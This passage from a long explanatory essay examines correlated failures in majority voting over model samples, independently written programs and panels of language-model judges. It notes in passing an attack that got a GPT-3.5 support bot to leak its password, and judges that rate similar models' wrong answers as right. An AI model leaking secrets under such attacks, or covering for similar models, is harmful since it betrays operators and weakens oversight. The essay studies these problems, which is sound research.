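Having the model write a program to solve the problem, then running it, worked better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong, which removed about one in eight wrong votes. Running a program means the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, but Ma and Zhang caution that their comparison doesn't show that this caused the improvement.

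### How often a failure repeats

Liu measured repeated failures by asking models the same yes-or-no question twice. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B, sampled at a temperature of 0.2, judged whether a sentence answered a question. Over 8,192 items, it was right both times on 6,869, wrong both times on 1,272, and right only once on 51. If one answer was wrong, the other was therefore also wrong 98 per cent of the time. Liu proves that taking the majority of three answers can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two answers disagree, or about 0.3 percentage points here.

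A higher temperature makes failures less repeatable. Llama 3.1-8B, judging whether two questions were duplicates at a temperature of 2, was wrong about 35 per cent of the time, but after failing once, it failed again on the same pair only 46 per cent of the time. On the part of the test where Liu made a third call, a vote of three raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

But the extra randomness also causes failures. In another test, Liu ran Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, at a temperature of 2 with a randomly chosen wording for each call. A vote of three raised its accuracy from 76.5 to 81.2 per cent. A single call with one direct wording got 84.3 per cent, so the vote recovered only part of the accuracy lost by varying the wording. Randomness can sometimes be worth the added failures. With one call each, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2 was 0.9 points less accurate than Llama at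 0.2, but with five votes each it was a point more accurate.

Making the samples more varied raises the chance that at least one is right. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this variety reliably improves a vote over many samples only if it makes the right answer more common than any single wrong answer.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can still work very well when every θ is low. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system sampled a language model until one answer led by three votes, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake.

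Suppose each move has two possible answers and the model picks the wrong one with probability θ. The chance that the wrong answer is first to lead by three votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − θ)/θ)³).

If θ, the chance that a single sample gets a move wrong, is 0.001 for every move, the vote will get any given move wrong about one time in a billion, so the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1 per cent. Without voting, we would expect about 1,000 mistakes. But if θ is 0.9 for even one move, the vote will get that move wrong 99.9 per cent of the time.

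A few moves needed notably more votes than the rest, which suggests that some inputs were harder for the model than others. The system reduced this problem by discarding responses that showed signs of trouble. The puzzle is an unusually favourable case, because the same simple rules govern every move. A tree that splits up a hard question would contain questions about many different things, so it would have more chances to include one with θ above one half.

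### Identical checkers that vote

Copies of a model can also vote on whether to accept an answer another copy has written. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes a system in which a generator writes an output and n identical checkers each approve or reject it. The generator keeps writing new outputs until at least k checkers approve one. The checkers differ only in their random draws. The right answer doesn't have to be the most common one, as long as the checkers are more likely to approve it than a wrong one.

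Let b be the fraction of the generator's outputs that are bad. A checker approves a good output with probability a_g and a bad one with probability a_b. If the checkers decide independently, the chance that a bad output passes is

P_b = P(Binomial(n, a_b) ≥ k),

and P_g is the same expression with a_g. The fraction of accepted outputs that are bad is then

b·P_b / (b·P_b + (1 − b)·P_g).

In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem, and a user then insisted on a different answer. The model's next answer was wrong 62 times out of 100. Checkers approved 21 per cent of wrong answers and 73 per cent of right ones. With six checkers, 156 of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong.

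In another test, a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret, and one attack made it reveal something about the password in 11 of 50 attempts. With six checkers, 3.2 per cent of accepted replies revealed something about the password.

Watts and Sokol say they required four approvals, but their formula gives their predicted failure rates of 15.5 and 2.2 per cent only if the threshold is three. With a threshold of four, it gives 3.7 and 0.4 per cent, so the experiments probably used three.

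The checkers in the algebra test saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's insistence couldn't influence them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving them a different input, and copies that saw the whole conversation might have done worse. In the password test, the checkers did see the attack.

The formula also assumes that all bad outputs are equally likely to be approved. In the password test, the checkers approved 32 of 168 bad replies, or 19 per cent, whereas the formula with a threshold of three predicts 8 per cent. Some bad replies were probably much more convincing than others. A second version of the formula allows for this by giving each sampled output its own approval rate. It predicts an overall failure rate of 4.2 per cent, compared with the 3.2 per cent observed.

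Using this second version, Watts and Sokol estimate that the system could reduce failures to one in a trillion at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer in the algebra test and 160 times in the password test. They prove that failures can become arbitrarily rare if the output that checkers approve most often is safe, but acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee that it is. They based their estimates on one prompt per test, sampled 100 times in one test and 50 times in the other, so they would almost certainly have missed a bad output that appears once in a million attempts.

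Suppose each checker approves such an output 99 per cent of the time and good outputs 95 per cent of the time. If 80 of 100 checkers must approve, nearly all good outputs pass, and so does the bad one, which still makes up about one in a million accepted outputs. If all 100 must approve, only 0.6 per cent of good outputs pass, compared with 37 per cent of bad ones. About one accepted output in 16,000 is then bad, so the stricter rule makes bad outputs about 60 times as common among those accepted.

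### What imitation changes

A tree of copies would use a model trained to imitate a chosen person, and the model's θ, its probability of failing on a given question, may differ from the person's. Even a perfect imitator matches the person's θ only at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, if the person fails on a question 1 per cent of the time, the imitator will too. For a one-word answer, lowering the temperature towards zero makes the imitator always give the person's most common answer. A failure with θ = 0.01 then disappears, while one with θ = 0.6 in a choice between two answers happens every time.

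Real imitators learn from a limited number of examples. If a person fails on one question in a million and answers 100,000 questions for the training data, the data has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none of these failures. The model may still learn some of them if they come from a habit of reasoning that shows in the person's other answers.

Training could easily introduce more errors than the person would make. If the person would fail on 1,000 of a billion questions, and the model gives a badly wrong answer to one more in every 100,000, that adds 10,000 failures. Comparing the model with the person on 100,000 questions would reveal only about one of these added failures, and getting to know the person better would reveal none. The tests that matter for the finished tree therefore have to be run on the model.

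*Announcing the Farlamp project* describes Richard Möhn's plan, funded by Christiano, to study what happens to an overseer's failures during this kind of training. Möhn planned to start from the code that Christiano and colleagues had used for iterated amplification, deliberately make the overseer fail, and measure how the failure rate changed. He would then repeat the experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of copying answers. He wanted to know whether amplification needs a separate method for making overseers more reliable, or whether ordinary training would be enough.

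Möhn's first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, found that the model became more reliable than the overseer it learned from. He called this encouraging but said the experiment yielded few insights. His other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of mistakes. He left AI alignment research in 2020 without publishing results from the reinforcement-learning part.

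Training can remove random failures much as a vote can. If an overseer answers 1,000 similar questions and gets ten wrong at random, 99 per cent of the training examples show the right pattern, and the model may learn to follow it consistently. But if the overseer gets such questions wrong every time, all 1,000 examples teach the mistake. Möhn's result is therefore encouraging about random failures but gives little reason to expect training to remove deterministic ones.

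No published follow-up seems to have injected failures into an amplification system built on a modern language model. A useful experiment would make the overseer fail according to a rule, such as getting every sum that contains a 7 wrong, and leave most of those sums out of the training data. Testing the model on the omitted sums would show how much of the overseer's failure set it had learned, and its mistakes on other sums would show how many failures it had added.

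## Twenty-seven programs written by different people

Asking the same overseer again, whether a person or a model, doesn't correct a mistake that the overseer nearly always makes, but somebody else might not make it. To measure how often different people fail on the same rare inputs, we would need each of them to answer more questions than anyone has time for. But people can write programs, and a program can respond to a million inputs.

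Engineers call a vote among separately written programs N-version programming, and their estimates of its reliability often assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption on twenty-seven programs written by different people.

### One specification and a million tests

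Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. It did this by checking fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given size. The students could consult any books but couldn't discuss the project with each other.

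Every program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Each got a different set, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program's. They counted a failure if a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

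Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. The worst failed on just under 1 per cent. But the programs often failed together, as the table shows. The middle column shows what we would expect if the programs failed independently at their individual rates.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs expected if independent | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
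| 2 | 126 | 551 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 343 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 242 |
| 5 | practically 0 | 73 |
| 6 | practically 0 | 32 |
| 7 | practically 0 | 12 |
| 8 | practically 0 | 2 |

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability P that two or more programs would fail on a given input if their failures were unrelated. Over n inputs, the number of such joint failures, K, should then be close to nP. They measured the difference in standard deviations:

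z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

The number of joint failures observed, K, was 1,255. This gave a z of 100.5, when anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives the expected number of joint failures as 127, about a tenth of the number observed.

Based on the counts in the table, when one randomly chosen program failed on an input, a second had about a 1.8 per cent chance of failing on it too. If the programs had failed independently, that chance would have been about 0.05 per cent.

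Programs from different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program and one Irvine program both failed on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. Another Virginia program failed on only 71 inputs, and two of the Irvine programs each failed on all 71.

### Same mistakes and same failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers to limited precision, so the two methods sometimes gave different results in borderline cases. Other students tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that the points are also in line if the angle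 is 180 degrees.

Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. People with similar gaps can make the same mistake even if they have never met.

Programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but made two or more fail together only eight times. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were on inputs where the first program also failed.

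Different mistakes can also cause failures on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently unrelated errors in these programs produced correlated failures, because some inputs were special cases that made several parts of the problem difficult. Two overseers with different misconceptions might similarly both fail on an unusual question.

Some of the correlation may also have come from the way the task combined its intermediate results. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that the specification contained many "or" operations, which can hide errors. If a program has to decide whether A or B is true, and B is true, a mistake about A makes no difference. For example, suppose two programs independently make internal errors on 1 per cent of inputs each, and errors affect the output on only one input in ten, the same inputs for both programs.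 Each program then visibly fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs, and both fail on 0.001 per cent, which is ten times the rate we would predict if their visible failures were independent. A tree of overseers may have this property too, since a wrong subanswer matters only when the final answer depends on it.

### The dispute over the students

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that better methods would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after publishing their first results.

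Critics objected that the programmers were students working on a small class project. The reply was that the critics' own experiments had also used students and small programs. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, but wrote a program whose faults still correlated with those in the program of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

The critics also thought 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson explained that they used these tests only to decide which programs entered the experiment, and that the students had already tested their own work. The programs' average failure rate was 0.07 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in one of the critics' experiments, though that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs.

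In another of their experiments, the critics found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted. But they counted faults instead of testing whether the programs failed together. Their 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, whereas the six-page launch specification left the students to choose their own. One of the critics later took part in an experiment organised by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, and its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently.

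The objection about student programmers is reasonable, but professionals might not have failed more independently. Knight and Leveson suggest that students might make more random mistakes. Bishop describes a German experiment with programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found at first and 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of those caused by the shared specification. If the same thing happens with people, vetting and training several overseers could make each more reliable but leave them with a larger share of failures in common.

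### How much a vote still gained

Voting among these programs was very useful even though their failures weren't independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed on average on about 700 of the million inputs, and a majority vote of three failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640-fold.

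Adding more voters would have reduced failures further. Based on the counts of joint failures, a vote of five randomly chosen programs would fail on about ten inputs, and a vote of nine on fewer than one. A vote of all 27 would never fail, because no more than eight of them failed on any input. In contrast, 27 copies of an average program would fail on the same 700 inputs as one copy. The experiment couldn't detect any mistakes that all the programs shared with the reference program, so these figures don't include them.

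Results also varied widely around the average. Littlewood and colleagues note in their later review that some votes of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The worst program accounted for about half of all failures, many of which the others could easily outvote. Without that program, the average improvement from a vote of three falls from 19-fold to 11-fold.

In the NASA experiment, the improvement ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on which sensor faults the researchers simulated. It was smallest in the condition where single programs were most reliable.

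This matters for deciding whether to use several ordinary overseers or put the same effort into one very good one. Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, reanalysed the 1986 data to answer the same question about programs. He concluded that several ordinary programs would usually be the better use of effort, and that their advantage would grow with higher reliability targets. Littlewood and colleagues object that this assumes voting helps more as programs improve, whereas the NASA data show the opposite trend. The question remains open because neither experiment was designed to study this.

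### Choosing a second overseer

The 27 students followed the same instructions. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what would happen if developers deliberately used different methods, so that their programs had trouble with different inputs. The same idea applies to overseers with different expertise.

Suppose θ_A(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen lawyer fails on question x, and θ_B(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen engineer does. Their average failure rates are p_A and p_B. If we pick one of each, the probability that both fail on a random question is

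P(both fail) = p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two groups tend to find the same questions hard, and negative if the questions one group finds hard tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, two overseers from different groups fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This can't happen with two overseers from the same group, because the covariance is then the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, and a variance can't be negative.

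For example, suppose half the questions are about contracts and half are about machinery. Lawyers fail on 1 per cent of the contract questions and 9 per cent of the machinery questions, and the figures are reversed for engineers. Each person fails on 5 per cent of questions overall, so two overseers whose failures were independent would both fail on 0.25 per cent. Two lawyers would both fail on 0.41 per cent, but a lawyer and an engineer would both fail on 0.09 per cent.

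A second overseer with different weaknesses can still be a bad choice. If the engineers instead fail on 60 per cent of contract questions and 20 per cent of machinery questions, a lawyer and an engineer will both fail on 1.2 per cent of all questions. That is below the 2 per cent expected if their failures were independent, but about three times the rate for two lawyers.

These figures are most relevant if one correct overseer is enough, for example because either can stop a dangerous action. In a majority vote of three, different weaknesses can lead to more failures. Suppose Alice fails on questions about tax and chemistry, Bob on chemistry and shipping, and Carol on shipping and tax. If each topic makes up 1 per cent of the questions, each person fails on 2 per cent. But two of the three fail on every question about these topics, so the majority fails on 3 per cent. Three copies of Alice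 would fail on only 2 per cent. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best combination of methods for a vote of three.

Negative covariance is possible in practice, but there is little evidence that it is common. Littlewood and colleagues report positive covariance in Littlewood and Miller's comparison of the Virginia and Irvine programs, and negative covariance in a different experiment that used deliberately planted errors. Bishop describes a clearer case from a project in which English, Norwegian and Finnish teams programmed a reactor protection system. One program had a fault that could only produce a wrong 1, and another had one that could only produce a wrong 0. Since the right answer was always 1 or 0, these faults never caused both programs to fail at once.

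An overseer who is too trusting and one who is too suspicious could complement each other in the same way, if the system had a good method for settling their disagreements. One might approve bad plans and the other reject good ones, but they would rarely both be wrong about the same plan. That alone is not enough, because a pair in which one approves everything and the other rejects everything is useless, even though the two are never both wrong.

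A different background is weak evidence that a second overseer will fail on different questions. Programs from the two universities still shared mistakes, and Bishop reports that the choice of programming language seemed to have little effect on such mistakes. Looking for someone who correctly answers questions the first overseer gets wrong would be more informative, though rare failures are hard to find. Littlewood and colleagues add that even when we know what mistakes a method tends to produce, we seldom know how often they will cause failures in use.

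### Programs written by language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with language models in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies, using software that lets a model write and correct programs. Each model wrote a program in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Ron and colleagues then ran these programs on a million random inputs.

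| | Students, 1986 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of a single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | 37 | 131 |

The models' programs failed less often than the students' on average, but votes among three of the models' programs failed more often than votes among three of the students'. The totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed together on about 419 inputs. That makes θ about 0.38 on those inputs, so even a vote of nine would fail on about a fifth of them. Most of the benefit of a vote of three came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the programs failed on an average of only 173 inputs each.

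The main shared mistake was in checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, thin triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by models from different companies. Ron and colleagues link many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, but this one looks like an ordinary geometry error.

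Models using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, wrote eleven of the programs that passed the acceptance tests, and all eleven completed the million tests without a failure. A vote among any three of them would therefore never have failed, but the same was true of about 68 per cent of all the possible votes of three. The acceptance tests couldn't have identified these programs in advance, since every program in the comparison had passed them. The experiment covers only one specification and one attempt per combination of model and language, so another run could produce quite different numbers. The models may also share training data, which could lead even models from different companies to make the same mistakes.

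## Nine language-model judges from seven families

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers. Some use a panel of models from different companies and take a majority vote, hoping the models will make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how many independent judges such a panel is worth.

The nine judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, with two each from OpenAI and Meta. Each judge read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" neither implies nor contradicts "The man is a professional musician".

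The main test used 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset, each already labelled by a hundred people. These annotators disagreed little on a third of the pairs, moderately on another third and a lot on the rest. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. Individual judges were wrong on 28 to 36 per cent of the pairs.

If the nine judges' failures were independent, we could multiply their error rates together and expect all nine to be wrong on about 0.04 pairs out of 1,000. They were all wrong on 51. They were all right on 290 pairs, compared with about 29 expected under independence. On 29 of the 51 failures, all nine chose the same wrong label, so there was no disagreement in the votes to indicate an error.

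### From nine votes to about two

The effective number of votes puts this overlap into one figure. Suppose each of k judges scores 1 on a question if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's scores, and φ the average correlation between two judges' scores. The fraction of the panel that is wrong is the average of the k scores, and its variance is

(1/k²) × (kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²) = σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k.

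The kσ² comes from the judges' own variances, and the other term comes from the correlations between them. With n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in the 1960s for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives the same formula for judges that give numerical scores.

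Nine independent judges have φ = 0 and nine effective votes. Nine identical copies that fail deterministically have φ = 1 and one effective vote. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

As the panel grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6. Adding a thousand more judges with the same average correlation would add less than half a vote. Groups of five drawn from the nine judges were worth 1.96 votes on average.

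Changing how the judges were prompted or sampled made little difference to the number of effective votes. The panel had 2.17 effective votes when the instructions were reworded, and the same number when answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Telling the judges to reason before answering reduced the number to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy by nearly three percentage points.

Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two responses to a request. The last column shows how accurate the vote would be if each judge kept its own error rates but failed independently.

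| Test | Effective votes | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best judge | Predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than independence would predict. Differences in question difficulty, which Kohli measured by disagreement among the human annotators, explained only about 7 per cent of the shortfall. Difficulty could still explain more of it, because a pair of sentences may be easy for people but hard for language models, in which case θ is high for the models even though the annotators agree.

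More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. A method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone lowered accuracy to 70.7 per cent. Across the four tests, neither method closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

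Another method chose weights to offset the correlations between judges. It did better on three of the tests and closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench, but it reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 86.2 per cent. Weights can't help when every judge gives the same wrong answer. When most of the judges share a mistake, the weights have to favour the minority on that question but not on the many questions where the majority is right.

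Removing a judge sometimes helped more than reweighting the votes. Kohli could make the nine-judge panel more accurate on MNLI by removing any one of six judges. Removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, raising accuracy by 1.3 points. Gemini's errors had a 0.60 correlation with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, higher than the correlation between the two OpenAI models or between the two Meta models.

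### People as judges and as the standard

Kohli estimates that people were worth more independent votes than the models, with an n_eff of 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random, in proportion to how many of the hundred annotators had chosen each label, and treated them as the votes of ten interchangeable people. If the formula used k = 10, the average correlation on MNLI was about 0.08, and nine people, to match the nine models, would be worth about 5.5 votes.

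This comparison favours people because the annotators' own majority defines the right answer. If 80 of the 100 annotators shared a misconception, it would count as the right answer, and any model that avoided it would be marked wrong. The dataset therefore can't show nearly everyone getting a question wrong, which is the kind of failure that matters most for a tree of overseers.

A high n_eff also doesn't mean the voters are accurate. Ten people who labelled the sentences by rolling dice would count as ten votes under this formula. Some of the annotators' apparent independence may come from carelessness or from different readings of ambiguous sentences.

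Mistakes in the standard can also make judges' errors look more correlated than they are. Afrin and Shihab prove that random error in the standard looks exactly like an error shared by every judge. Suppose nine judges each answer 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly, the standard is also wrong on 10 per cent, and all these errors are independent. Each judge will disagree with the standard on 18 per cent of questions, and the measured correlation will be 0.39. The formula then gives 2.18 effective votes, the same as Kohli's result, even though the judges' errors are independent.

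This is a serious concern for MNLI, where many of the sentences are ambiguous. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of pairs on which annotators disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the label counted as correct.

But ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. It was worth even fewer on RewardBench, where the right answers don't come from a vote among annotators.

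### Stronger models and shared mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes among many more models. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

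When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether both models came from the same company. According to their fitted equation for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to about 74 per cent. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

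Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reach a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement we would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

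For example, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on four-option questions would agree about 81 per cent of the time if they answered independently. If they actually agree 95 per cent of the time, their similarity is about 0.73. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so little of the trend seems to come from strong models missing only the hardest questions, where models might tend to make the same mistakes.

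Kohli's results support the same conclusion, though they come from far fewer models. Panels of seven of the nine judges were worth 2.09 independent votes on average, but a panel containing the most accurate judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93.

Even so, stronger models can fail together less often overall, because each fails less often. If two models are each wrong on 30 per cent of questions with a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 15 per cent. If two stronger models are each wrong on 10 per cent with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on about 6 per cent. However, when one of the stronger models is wrong, the other is also wrong 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the weaker pair, so a second strong model catches a smaller share of the first one's mistakes.

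Language models also judge similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for the accuracy of the models being judged.

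A judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it counted shared wrong answers as right. The extreme case is one copy of an overseer checking another copy's work.

### Legal questions and rubrics

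Two studies from autumn 2026 include more recent models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

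On all but five questions, at least one model was right, so a judge that always picked the best answer could have scored 98.4 per cent. The five exceptions show how hard it is to recognise a genuine shared failure. One question referred to a document that the models didn't have, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a contested legal doctrine. On the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models may have preferred a more specific option.

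Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a judge with a different design would make different mistakes. They compared Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted grade, with three ordinary language models that reason before answering. The judges graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against rubrics, which are lists of criteria.

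For each of seven sets of texts, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong grades that Jev had given most confidently. The three language models repeated 96 per cent of these mistakes. To estimate the rate expected if the errors were independent, the researchers counted how often each model gave the same wrong grade to other texts with the same criterion and human grade. The expected rate was only about 50 per cent.

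Three more expensive language models from the same companies repeated 95 per cent of the mistakes, almost the same result as the original three. These weren't the companies' most capable models, though, and two of them were older than the models they replaced. The judges repeated somewhat fewer of the confident mistakes made by a second model of Jev's type, from Perplexity. The original three repeated 86.5 per cent of them, and the more expensive ones about 80 per cent. Combining the judges' grades never clearly improved on the most accurate judge.

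In the sets where several people had graded each text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on grades that those people disagreed about, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of a vague criterion.

### What a panel still offers

These results compare a vote with the panel's best member, but a panel often does better than its average member. In 2024, Verga and colleagues reported that panels of smaller models from different companies judged better than a single large model across six datasets. Kohli sees no contradiction, because that work compared panels with an average judge. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the MNLI pairs, while its members averaged 67.5 per cent. On the Colombian law questions, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average.

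Without an answer key, nobody can be sure which judge is best. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI. Using a panel gives some protection against choosing a poor judge. That protection may matter more for rare failures, since the judge that does best on common questions may not do best on rare ones.

Panels work better when their members are about equally accurate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that combining answers from three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the single best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. The different models did better in all 60 random splits of the sampled answers. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, so by Kish's formula three answers were equivalent to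 about 1.6 and 1.2 independent votes, respectively. On a set of maths problems, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models without matching their accuracy. On average, a trio's majority vote scored about ten points below its best member on a difficult test and two points below on an easier one. The two weaker models can outvote the strongest even when their mistakes differ from its own.

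### Questions that every judge gets wrong

The effective number of votes (n_eff) is a poor measure of how often a whole panel fails together on rare questions. It is an average over all the questions in a test, and common errors dominate that average. If we added one question in a million on which all nine of Kohli's judges fail, n_eff would change by less than 0.00001, but a billion questions would include 1,000 failures that no vote among the judges could correct.

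The formula also uses only the correlations between pairs, which don't determine how often three or more judges fail together. For example, three judges could each be wrong half the time in either of two ways. In the first case, either none or exactly two of them are wrong, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely. In the second, either exactly one or all three are wrong, and the four possible outcomes are again equally likely. Every pair of judges is uncorrelated in both cases, so n_eff is 3 in both, but the probability that all three are wrong together is zero in the first case and one quarter in the second.

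The same problem arises with Kohli's figures. The first two panels in this table are invented. Their members are wrong on about 32 per cent of 1,000 questions, and their average correlation is 0.391, so both panels have 2.18 effective votes.

| Panel of nine | All nine wrong | Majority vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 on 158 questions and 0.2 on the rest | 158 | 174 |
| θ = 0.59 on 552 questions and 0 on the rest | 5 | 391 |
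| Kohli's judges on MNLI | 51 | 280 |

Of the two invented panels, the one that fails unanimously more often has the more accurate majority vote.

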